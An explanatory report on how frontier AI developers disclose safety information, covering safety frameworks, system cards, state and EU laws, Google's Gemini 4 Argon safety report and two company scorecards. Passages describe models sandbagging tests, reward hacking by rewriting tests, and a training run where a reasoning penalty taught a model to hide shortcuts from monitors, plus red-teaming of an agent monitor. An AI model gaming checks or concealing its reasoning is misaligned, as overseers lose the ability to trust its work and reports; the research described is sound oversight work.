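# Voluntary and mandated safety reporting by frontier AI developers

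## Who reports what about AI safety, and to whom

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. They test their models for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and publish part of what they find. For years they did this almost entirely by choice. Since 2025 the European Union and several US states have begun to require some of it by law, while the rest remains voluntary.

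### Why outsiders depend on developers

Outsiders who want to know how dangerous a model is have to rely mostly on its developer. The developer knows what data went into the model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this information stays inside the company, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Testing publicly available models gives only a partial picture, because the leading companies also have more capable models that they use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026)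 proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of those internal models.

Developers also lack full information about their own models. Tests before release are a poor guide to how a model will behave in use, and in experiments some models have done worse on a test than they could do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A complete and honest safety report can therefore still be wrong. In 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to detect that an update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter its users. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued that outside experts might have spotted the mistake if they had seen how OpenAI tested the model.

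Sharing information can harm the company that does it. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) writes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so it knows these fears at first hand but also has an interest in them. Security is another reason not to share, since a detailed account of a model's weak points is useful to attackers. But secrecy can also hide bad practice. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that says nothing about its training data is protecting a trade secret or has used copyrighted work without a licence.

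The Forum lets its members share information with each other that they will not make public. In March 2025 they agreed to share information on vulnerabilities in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. So far only Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part. The Forum credits the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" but does not describe any. It also wants lawmakers to ensure that taking part does not trigger a legal duty to report, arguing that companies would otherwise share less. This position suits the industry, but such a duty could plausibly discourage sharing, and any law on reporting has to deal with that.

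### Three channels

Information about risk reaches outsiders through the companies' own reports, through scrutiny by academics and nonprofits, and through disclosure that governments require.

The companies themselves publish mainly two kinds of report, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. It typically names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will test for them and what protections it will add if a model develops them. A system card, or model card, describes one model's test results and safeguards, usually around the time of release. The commitments in safety frameworks vary a good deal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety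 Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for models in use, but only eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

This channel is flawed because the company examines itself. When Anthropic published its first framework, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged to VentureBeat that if one firm both releases and tests models, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy" (*Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*). The company also decides when to publish. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the safety results, and Transformer pointed out that during those weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had done any safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same year with no system card.

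Academics and nonprofits can correct for some of this. Many of them work from public documents, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies and found that only three had committed to keep publishing their risk assessments. This kind of study can show that a promise is vague or missing, but checking whether a company keeps its promise requires an outside assessor with access to the company. Assessors sometimes get that access. An October 2026 account in METR's *Updates* describes how one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that a review of public documents could not have revealed, but work of this kind needs the company's cooperation.

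Governments can require a developer to publish a document, submit it in confidence, or report when something goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum defines an incident report as a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. The Forum wants qualifying events defined narrowly, arguing that too many minor reports would obscure the serious ones, and it would leave near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing. Under this approach, a regulator may not learn of a near miss until a similar event causes harm.

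Voluntary and mandatory reporting can be hard to separate. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it exists to support compliance with the EU's AI Act, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The Act is binding whether or not a company signs the Code.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text quoted by METR. The state lists the topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company writes the policy and is then legally required to follow it. This might lead cautious companies to promise little.

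### Reporting before 2025

The system card goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018), which a group of researchers, most of them at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019. They were concerned about fairness. Commercial face recognition made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and people discovered this only once the products were in use. The paper proposed that every released model come with a card of one or two pages. The card would have nine sections, from intended use to caveats, and give separate results for groups of people by age, sex or skin type. One of the two sample cards covered a tool for detecting toxic comments. The tool's first version had done badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better, which the researchers took as a reason to issue an updated card with each release.

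The model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues allowed for trade secrets. They acknowledged that its usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that the cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and they also recommended third-party audits. Frontier developers have since extended the cards to cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, but the company selling the model still writes the card.

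Anthropic (2023) published the first safety framework, a responsible scaling policy, on 19 September 2023. Such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections. ARC Evals, the nonprofit later renamed METR, had been working on the idea with companies. Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded what the protections for its level could safely handle. Anthropic would test for this every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods.

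That policy's reporting commitments were looser. Anthropic promised a model card for each significant new model and said it would share evaluation results publicly "where possible", in some cases after a delay, but it set no regular schedule for public reporting. The internal reporting terms were stricter. A designated officer would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance, and would have to note any deficiencies.

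A week after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, ARC Evals explained the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a page that METR still hosts. ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks. A month later it reworded that passage because some readers had feared that people would see the policies as a good substitute for regulation. It hoped that companies could try out tests and thresholds quickly, that outsiders could criticise them, and that regulators could later build on them. SB 53 suggests that this last part of the plan worked, at least in that lawmakers adopted the form of these policies.

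One company's policy became an industry promise in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France. The companies included the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's copy, calls for public transparency about how the companies carry out their promises, with a broad exception. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies. They should still give the fuller version to trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The text does not specify who decides when the exception applies, and it sets no penalty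 for a company that publishes nothing.

METR's December 2025 list included frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories to the Seoul commitments, plus two from companies outside that group, Magic and NVIDIA. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not on it. Ten out of sixteen is a fair result for a promise without a penalty, but a framework's existence is little evidence of its quality. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) groups the Seoul commitments with the EU's binding rules as two attempts to achieve transparency about safety practices.

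The United States tried to make some reporting compulsory through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. According to SC Media's summary, the order required developers of the most powerful models to report their plans, cybersecurity measures and red-team results to the federal government. (Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to see how it fails.) The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not propose a detailed rule until September 2024.

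According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal would have required developers to notify the Bureau every quarter of any model that passed 10²⁶ computing operations, and to include their plans for the following six months. The Bureau would then have sent them questions. Covered companies with nothing to report would have had to affirm that each quarter, according to AGORA's entry on the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Unlike a system card, these reports could have told officials about a model before it existed, even if the company never released it.

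The proposed rule never took effect, as the Biden administration left office without finalizing it, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). That halted both the rulemaking and the requirement to submit safety test results, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month, told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. For some months afterwards, American developers' only nationwide commitments on safety reporting were voluntary.

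### Four questions to ask of any report

Reporting arrangements differ so much that "transparency" is too blunt a word for comparing them. Four questions do better.

The developer, which knows the most and has the most to lose, usually writes the report. An outside assessor may write it instead, but will have seen only what the developer chose to show.

Safety reports differ in who may read them. Anyone can read a system card, including competitors and attackers. A confidential report goes only to a government body or an outside assessor, so it can include more detail, but the public has to trust whoever reads it.

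Release-triggered safety reports are due when a model goes on sale, so a model the company uses only internally may never require one. Periodic reports are due at fixed intervals, whether or not a model has been released, as under the failed federal rule. Incident reports are due only after something goes wrong.

An organization with access to the evidence needed to check a safety report may lack the legal power to punish the company if the report is false, late or missing. METR, for example, has had inside access to companies it has no power to fine. Conversely, a regulator that can fine a company may have to rely solely on what the company tells it.

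## A developer's own account: Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google published its own account of the risks of Gemini 4 Argon when it released the model. Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon", and Google opened it to developers, businesses and the public on 13 October. The same day, Google published a model card, a short post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), which runs to more than ninety pages. Google DeepMind currently puts full results in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards. California now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model, and a system card can serve as one, but the company largely decides how much detail to give.

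### What a reader can check

The report begins with Google's safeguards, which include safety training, protections that run while people use the model, and monitoring of accounts after launch. Most of the rest assesses four severe risks. Three involve people misusing the model for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot reliably stop it. For each risk, Google assesses whether Argon has reached a critical capability level, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets at the point where a model could pose severe risk without additional safeguards.

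The report's coverage is broad. Google looked at whether the model recognised the tests on weapons and did badly on purpose, and it listed the key assumptions behind its conclusions about loss of control. The assessments of the three misuse risks each have a section on independent external testing. The loss-of-control assessment has no such section, even though Google seems to rely most on its own judgement there.

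Anyone with access to Argon can rerun a public benchmark or try to break the safeguards, so outsiders would probably discover a false claim about either. Other claims are much harder to check. Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The first result is more reassuring if the tests were very tempting, which outsiders can't judge without seeing them. The second result comes from training records that only Google has.

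Google also found that AI had not significantly sped up its AI research as a whole, though some parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Six weeks later, according to The News International, Kavukcuoglu told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could matter a lot to some improvements without speeding up the whole process, but nobody outside Google has the records to confirm this.

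### The misplaced penalty

The report discloses a mistake in how Google penalised reward hacking during training. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score without doing the task, as models sometimes do by rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. Developers penalise these shortcuts, and they also read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because the model often mentions there that it is taking one. In one training run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to this reasoning too, so the model could lose marks for writing about a shortcut as well as for taking one.

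*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the passage, which comes more than ninety pages into the report. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while open talk of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty's pressure on the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

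The 61% figure counts words rather than shortcuts. If shortcuts became 26% more common, as the features associated with them did, the number the model disclosed in its reasoning fell by only about a tenth, and the number it did not disclose roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved when it was getting worse. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

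Outsiders could hardly have learned this without Google's report. Google never released the model from that run, and testing the final model would not have been enough, because the evidence is in how the reasoning and solutions changed over training. Even an outside assessor with access to Google's records would have had to know which run to ask about.

Publishing the error helped Google support its own policy with data and warn other developers about an easy mistake. Readers may also trust the rest of a report more if it includes an embarrassing error. They might wonder whether the same thing had happened in a model people use, but that risk was modest because the run was small and Google could present it as a lesson. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that Google will publish an embarrassing error when doing so is useful, but weaker evidence that it would publish a similar error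 in its flagship model.

Even a candid developer can report only what its tests measure. Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to have more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for measuring such control did not exist yet. A model with this control could keep its plans out of the text that monitors read.

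### The late and missing cards of 2025

Eighteen months before Argon, Google published much less about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published it late. It launched the model in late March 2025 as its most capable yet, but without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw the missing card as a breach of the Seoul commitments and of promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, records Google's explanation that the release was experimental. The risk depends on who can use a model, whatever the company calls it, so this explanation would be fair for a small trial but is a poor one for a model promoted to the public.

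The card that followed was six pages long. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that rule, the fullest evidence came only after people had been using the model for months. On 27 June, three months after launch, Google released the version of the card that researchers later studied.

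According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1, saying that it was "not a frontier model". This is somewhat reasonable, since OpenAI published a card for its stronger reasoning model o3 in the same month, and a weaker model is less likely to bring new dangers. But OpenAI made this judgement itself and benefited from it, and without a card outsiders had little evidence to check it against.

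xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, about six weeks later. The company did better with its next model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from 19 September, describes safety tests that it ran before release. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covered malicious use and loss of control, and assessed the model's capabilities in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and manipulation.

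Developers also differed widely in how much they tested, or at least in how much they published. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute counted more than ten chemical and biological evaluations in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and found none for DeepSeek's R1 (*Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025).

Google has since become more punctual. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model was released. Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered severe risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both documents and was still disappointed that Google did not name its external testers, who could at least have confirmed the basic facts at release. Google knew California's disclosure law was coming, but the law took effect only in January 2026, so it cannot be the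 whole reason for the improvement. Public criticism probably helped too.

### Whether the results support the conclusions

A safety report can be published on time and full of data and still not justify its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025, in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The companies had concluded that their models' capabilities were not too dangerous. But the models often did well on the tests, and the companies usually did not explain why such results indicated safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking. Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models because their elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing time used to get a model's best performance) was weak, and that they shared too little for outsiders to tell how large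 the error was.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give examples that support much of this. They studied the chemical and biological tests in the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because these reports were among the most detailed of that spring.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other published work. The model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, a developer whose model scores at expert level should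 explain why it is safe, and a chart of Gemini models alone does not show readers that such an explanation is needed.

The format of a test can hide progress, as it did in the o3 report. OpenAI used a version of the same virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. But OpenAI could have warned readers that scores on the easier version might have reached a ceiling, and it did clearly explain a similar change to another test.

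Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave a score on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but included no sample question. Readers could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning an attack, so they could learn little from the score.

The companies have given partial answers to such criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 report that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". This concedes Stein-Perlman's point about elicitation, but OpenAI didn't say how far off the results might be. In its safety framework, it promised to publish its reasoning for each decision to deploy a model, which is what Stein-Perlman found missing. Anthropic promised to release key information but not sensitive details. Withholding those details is reasonable for questions about weapons, but a developer could also cite sensitivity to withhold weak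 evidence.

Later in 2025 the companies changed their claim. Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. They argued that the models were safe anyway, because filters would block dangerous answers and security would stop extremists from stealing the models. This is more candid, and it makes tests of the safeguards as important as tests of the model. The AI safety group FAR.AI had already argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Together, these results show how well the protections work and how bad a failure would be. The Argon report has eight pages on its misuse safeguards, including attempts to break them.

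### Proposed reporting standards

Several groups have tried to specify what a good report should contain. The most detailed proposal for dangerous capabilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and modelled the proposal partly on reporting standards in clinical medicine. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They cover what threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, how well the model and people did, and how the developer interpreted the results.

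When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three reports, no evaluation in Gemini 2.5 Pro's report met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, even counting those partly met. The best evaluation in the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. These scores should be read with some caution, because all three graders had helped write the standard and the reports came out before it existed. The graders sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them. They noted that reports seemed to be getting more detailed over time.

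The gaps common to all three reports are more informative than the scores. None gave an example question or a full account of elicitation. None stated concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether any result would have counted as dangerous. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may fear helping attackers, revealing commercially valuable methods or letting test questions leak into training data. STREAM offers workable solutions to most of these concerns. The developer can black out the sensitive part of a question, or give the full details to an independent body that publicly states what it checked.

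Readers have little reason to trust that body if they know nothing about it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. They propose that every report include these.

A checklist also encourages companies to write reports that satisfy the checklist. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for organising published test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues likewise limit STREAM to the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for perfectly documenting a badly chosen test. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risk, so nothing on its list would have prompted Google to disclose the misplaced penalty.

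## Two academic scorecards: the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index

STREAM and similar standards help readers judge one report at a time. Two other projects score and rank whole companies, so that customers, journalists and lawmakers can see which ones are falling behind. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) counted what 13 companies had disclosed about their main foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of mostly academics graded how responsibly nine companies behave. The two rankings could in principle differ considerably, because a company can be open about unsafe practices or secretive about careful ones.

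### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Transparency Index consists of 100 questions, called indicators. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and human labour. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The other thirty-six cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each question is worth one point, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests. Only ten questions are directly about risks and safeguards, though a few others, such as those on incidents and whistleblowers, also relate to safety.

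In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to answer every question in writing. Seven agreed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers did not want to leave out companies as important as Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, so they searched public documents for information on six companies that had not submitted answers. They also had an AI agent do the same search. The agent found more than the researchers did for five of the six companies, but people made all the scoring decisions.

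Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could object, clarify or disclose more, whether or not it had submitted answers. This stage raised the average score by almost ten points.

The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which hosts the index, shows how one indicator is scored. Indicator 50 concerns the outside organisations that evaluated the model before release. To earn the point, a company must name them, describe the terms of their work, such as who controls publication of the results, and disclose any payments. OpenAI cited the system card for its o3 model, which named the American and British governments' AI institutes and the testing groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The card gave neither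 the terms nor the payments, so OpenAI scored 0.

OpenAI submitted the same system card paragraph for three indicators and received a point for one of them, indicator 51, which concerns the parties a company has contracted to evaluate risks. The paragraph scored 0 on indicator 40, which concerns special access to the model, because OpenAI had not given totals for everyone with such access.

The strict rule for indicator 50 is reasonable, since readers can't judge how independent a tester is without knowing about payments and control over the results. But yes-or-no scoring gives OpenAI, which named five testers, the same score as a company that names none. Anthropic complained about this kind of scoring. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company had disclosed what kinds of input and output its model handles but not the model's size or architecture. It asked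 the researchers either to award the point for basic properties or to split the question up, but they kept the score at 0. Anthropic also doubted that the number of customers with early access showed "how responsible we are being". It probably doesn't, but the index measures openness, and the researchers left that score at 0 too.

Under the scoring rules, a company could earn all five points on safeguards by stating that it does nothing to reduce its model's risks or to stop thieves from copying the model. Those points are defensible because the admission would be valuable to the public, but they would reward the company for openness, even though it had no safeguards.

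IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14. IBM earned every point for risks, but the results it submitted covered harms such as violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information, not weapons or loss of control. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs. Its score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but IBM had less to lose from disclosure than a company whose rivals badly want to know how its model works.

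The 2025 results on safety testing were poor. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue the company.

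### How much of the movement was real

The average Transparency Index score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. Much of this movement came from changes in how the researchers ran the index and which companies they scored, so the averages alone don't show that the industry opened up and then closed again.

The questions were the same in 2023 and 2024, but the researchers used only public information in 2023 and asked companies to submit answers in 2024. Companies then disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. Some disclosures were easy to make, such as several companies' statements that they had used no human labour to create training data. Other companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. These disclosures benefited the public, but companies made them voluntarily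 and could stop.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of contacted companies agreed to submit answers in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. This drop lowered scores, because researchers working from public documents can't find what a company has never published. The six companies whose answers the researchers compiled averaged 25 points, against 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Companies that refuse to take part also seem to be more secretive in general. On six questions where the researchers could easily check the public record, the companies that took part scored somewhat higher, at 4.6 points against 3.5.

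The researchers also changed most of the questions. Of the 100 in 2025, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Many became harder. Previously, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for.

Based on a rough breakdown of the published scores, about half of the 17-point fall came from four companies scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged only 21.5. About three points came from the departure of five companies that had scored well in 2024. The nine companies scored in both years fell by about six points on average, mostly because Mistral dropped from 55 to 18. Mistral had stopped submitting answers, and its flagship had changed from a model anyone could download to a closed one. Among the seven companies that wrote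 their own answers in both years, the average fell by only about two points, even though the questions had become harder.

Transparency did not collapse overall, but some companies' scores changed a great deal. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, and Meta fell from 60 to 31.

Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average score rose by about seven points from 2023 to 2025. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66, Amazon from 12 to 39 and Anthropic from 36 to 46. Google barely changed, going from 40 to 41. Meta fell from 54 to 31 and OpenAI from 48 to 35, which took them from the two highest scores of the six to the two lowest.

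Meta's lower score seems to reflect a real drop in transparency. The company submitted answers in both years, and harder questions can't explain why it lost 29 points when Amazon lost two. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. Meta's report on Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour the company was trying to prevent, but Wan and colleagues found no such list for Llama 4 anywhere.

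Other companies also stopped disclosing some information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the size of its training data, the computing power it used or its carbon emissions in 2025, though it still came third. These comparisons are the index's best evidence of changed behaviour, because neither new questions nor new companies can explain them. But there are only a few of them, and most concern training rather than safety.

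The companies' reasons for secrecy vary in quality. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued more specifically that the amount of computing power, combined with details of the model's design and data, could help rivals or attackers work out its methods. That argument is plausible for computing power but hardly applies to risk tests. Google did not disclose which outside organisations it had contracted to evaluate risks, though their names would not help anyone copy Gemini.

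### Grading what companies do

In the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute tries to judge the practices themselves. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

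The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered, and the institute published their replies in full. The survey covers matters on which companies publish little, such as whistleblowing policies and internal use of models. It also covers financial ties to outside testers, one of the details missing from OpenAI's answer on indicator 50.

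Seven reviewers then graded the companies from A to F. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C (2.28 and 2.01), Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine got an F.

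Small changes in letter grade mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02. Between editions, the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and either change could easily have moved the score that much. xAI's drop from a D to an F was much larger and harder to dismiss.

Companies did best on information sharing, the only domain in which none failed. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. The other five got a D or D-. The reviewers credited Anthropic with publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions for the model in its products) and a specification of how the model should behave. They praised OpenAI for reporting regularly on how it disrupts malicious use of its systems.

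The information-sharing grades measure disclosure less than the domain's name suggests. Five of the domain's ten indicators concern what the institute calls voluntary cooperation: reporting to a G7 scheme, signing the EU Code of Practice, adhering to the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral signed both the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. It received a D- for information sharing and an F in every other domain, so its signatures may have earned it more credit than anything it published.

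The institute also found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It concluded that companies' stated commitments do not reliably indicate what they do, and cited several companies' weakening of their pledges to pause development. This is a problem for the index, since much of its evidence consists of documents in which companies describe their own commitments.

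The grades also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) came out in December of that year but only covered evidence up to 8 November. By the time it was published, Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released new models that the reviewers had not considered. The Transparency Index is even slower. The 2025 edition took a year to produce, and the researchers published scores in December for the flagship models of the previous May.

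### Companies in both rankings

Eight companies appear in both indexes. The table gives their total scores on the Transparency Index, the points they earned on its ten questions about risks and safeguards, and their overall grades on the AI Safety Index.

| Company | Transparency Index 2025 (out of 100) | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | C+ (2.66) |
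| Google | 41 | 3 | C (2.01) |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | F (0.47) |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | F (0.33) |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | F (0.65) |

The two rankings are fairly similar, with Anthropic first and xAI and Mistral near the bottom. DeepSeek's position differs most between them. It earned more transparency points than Meta because it released its model for anyone to download and disclosed more about computing power than any company except IBM and Writer. But it earned none for monitoring its model after release or for helping customers protect against attacks, and the safety reviewers gave it a failing grade. Its disclosures are much more useful to researchers who want to study or rebuild a model than to someone who wants to know whether the model is dangerous.

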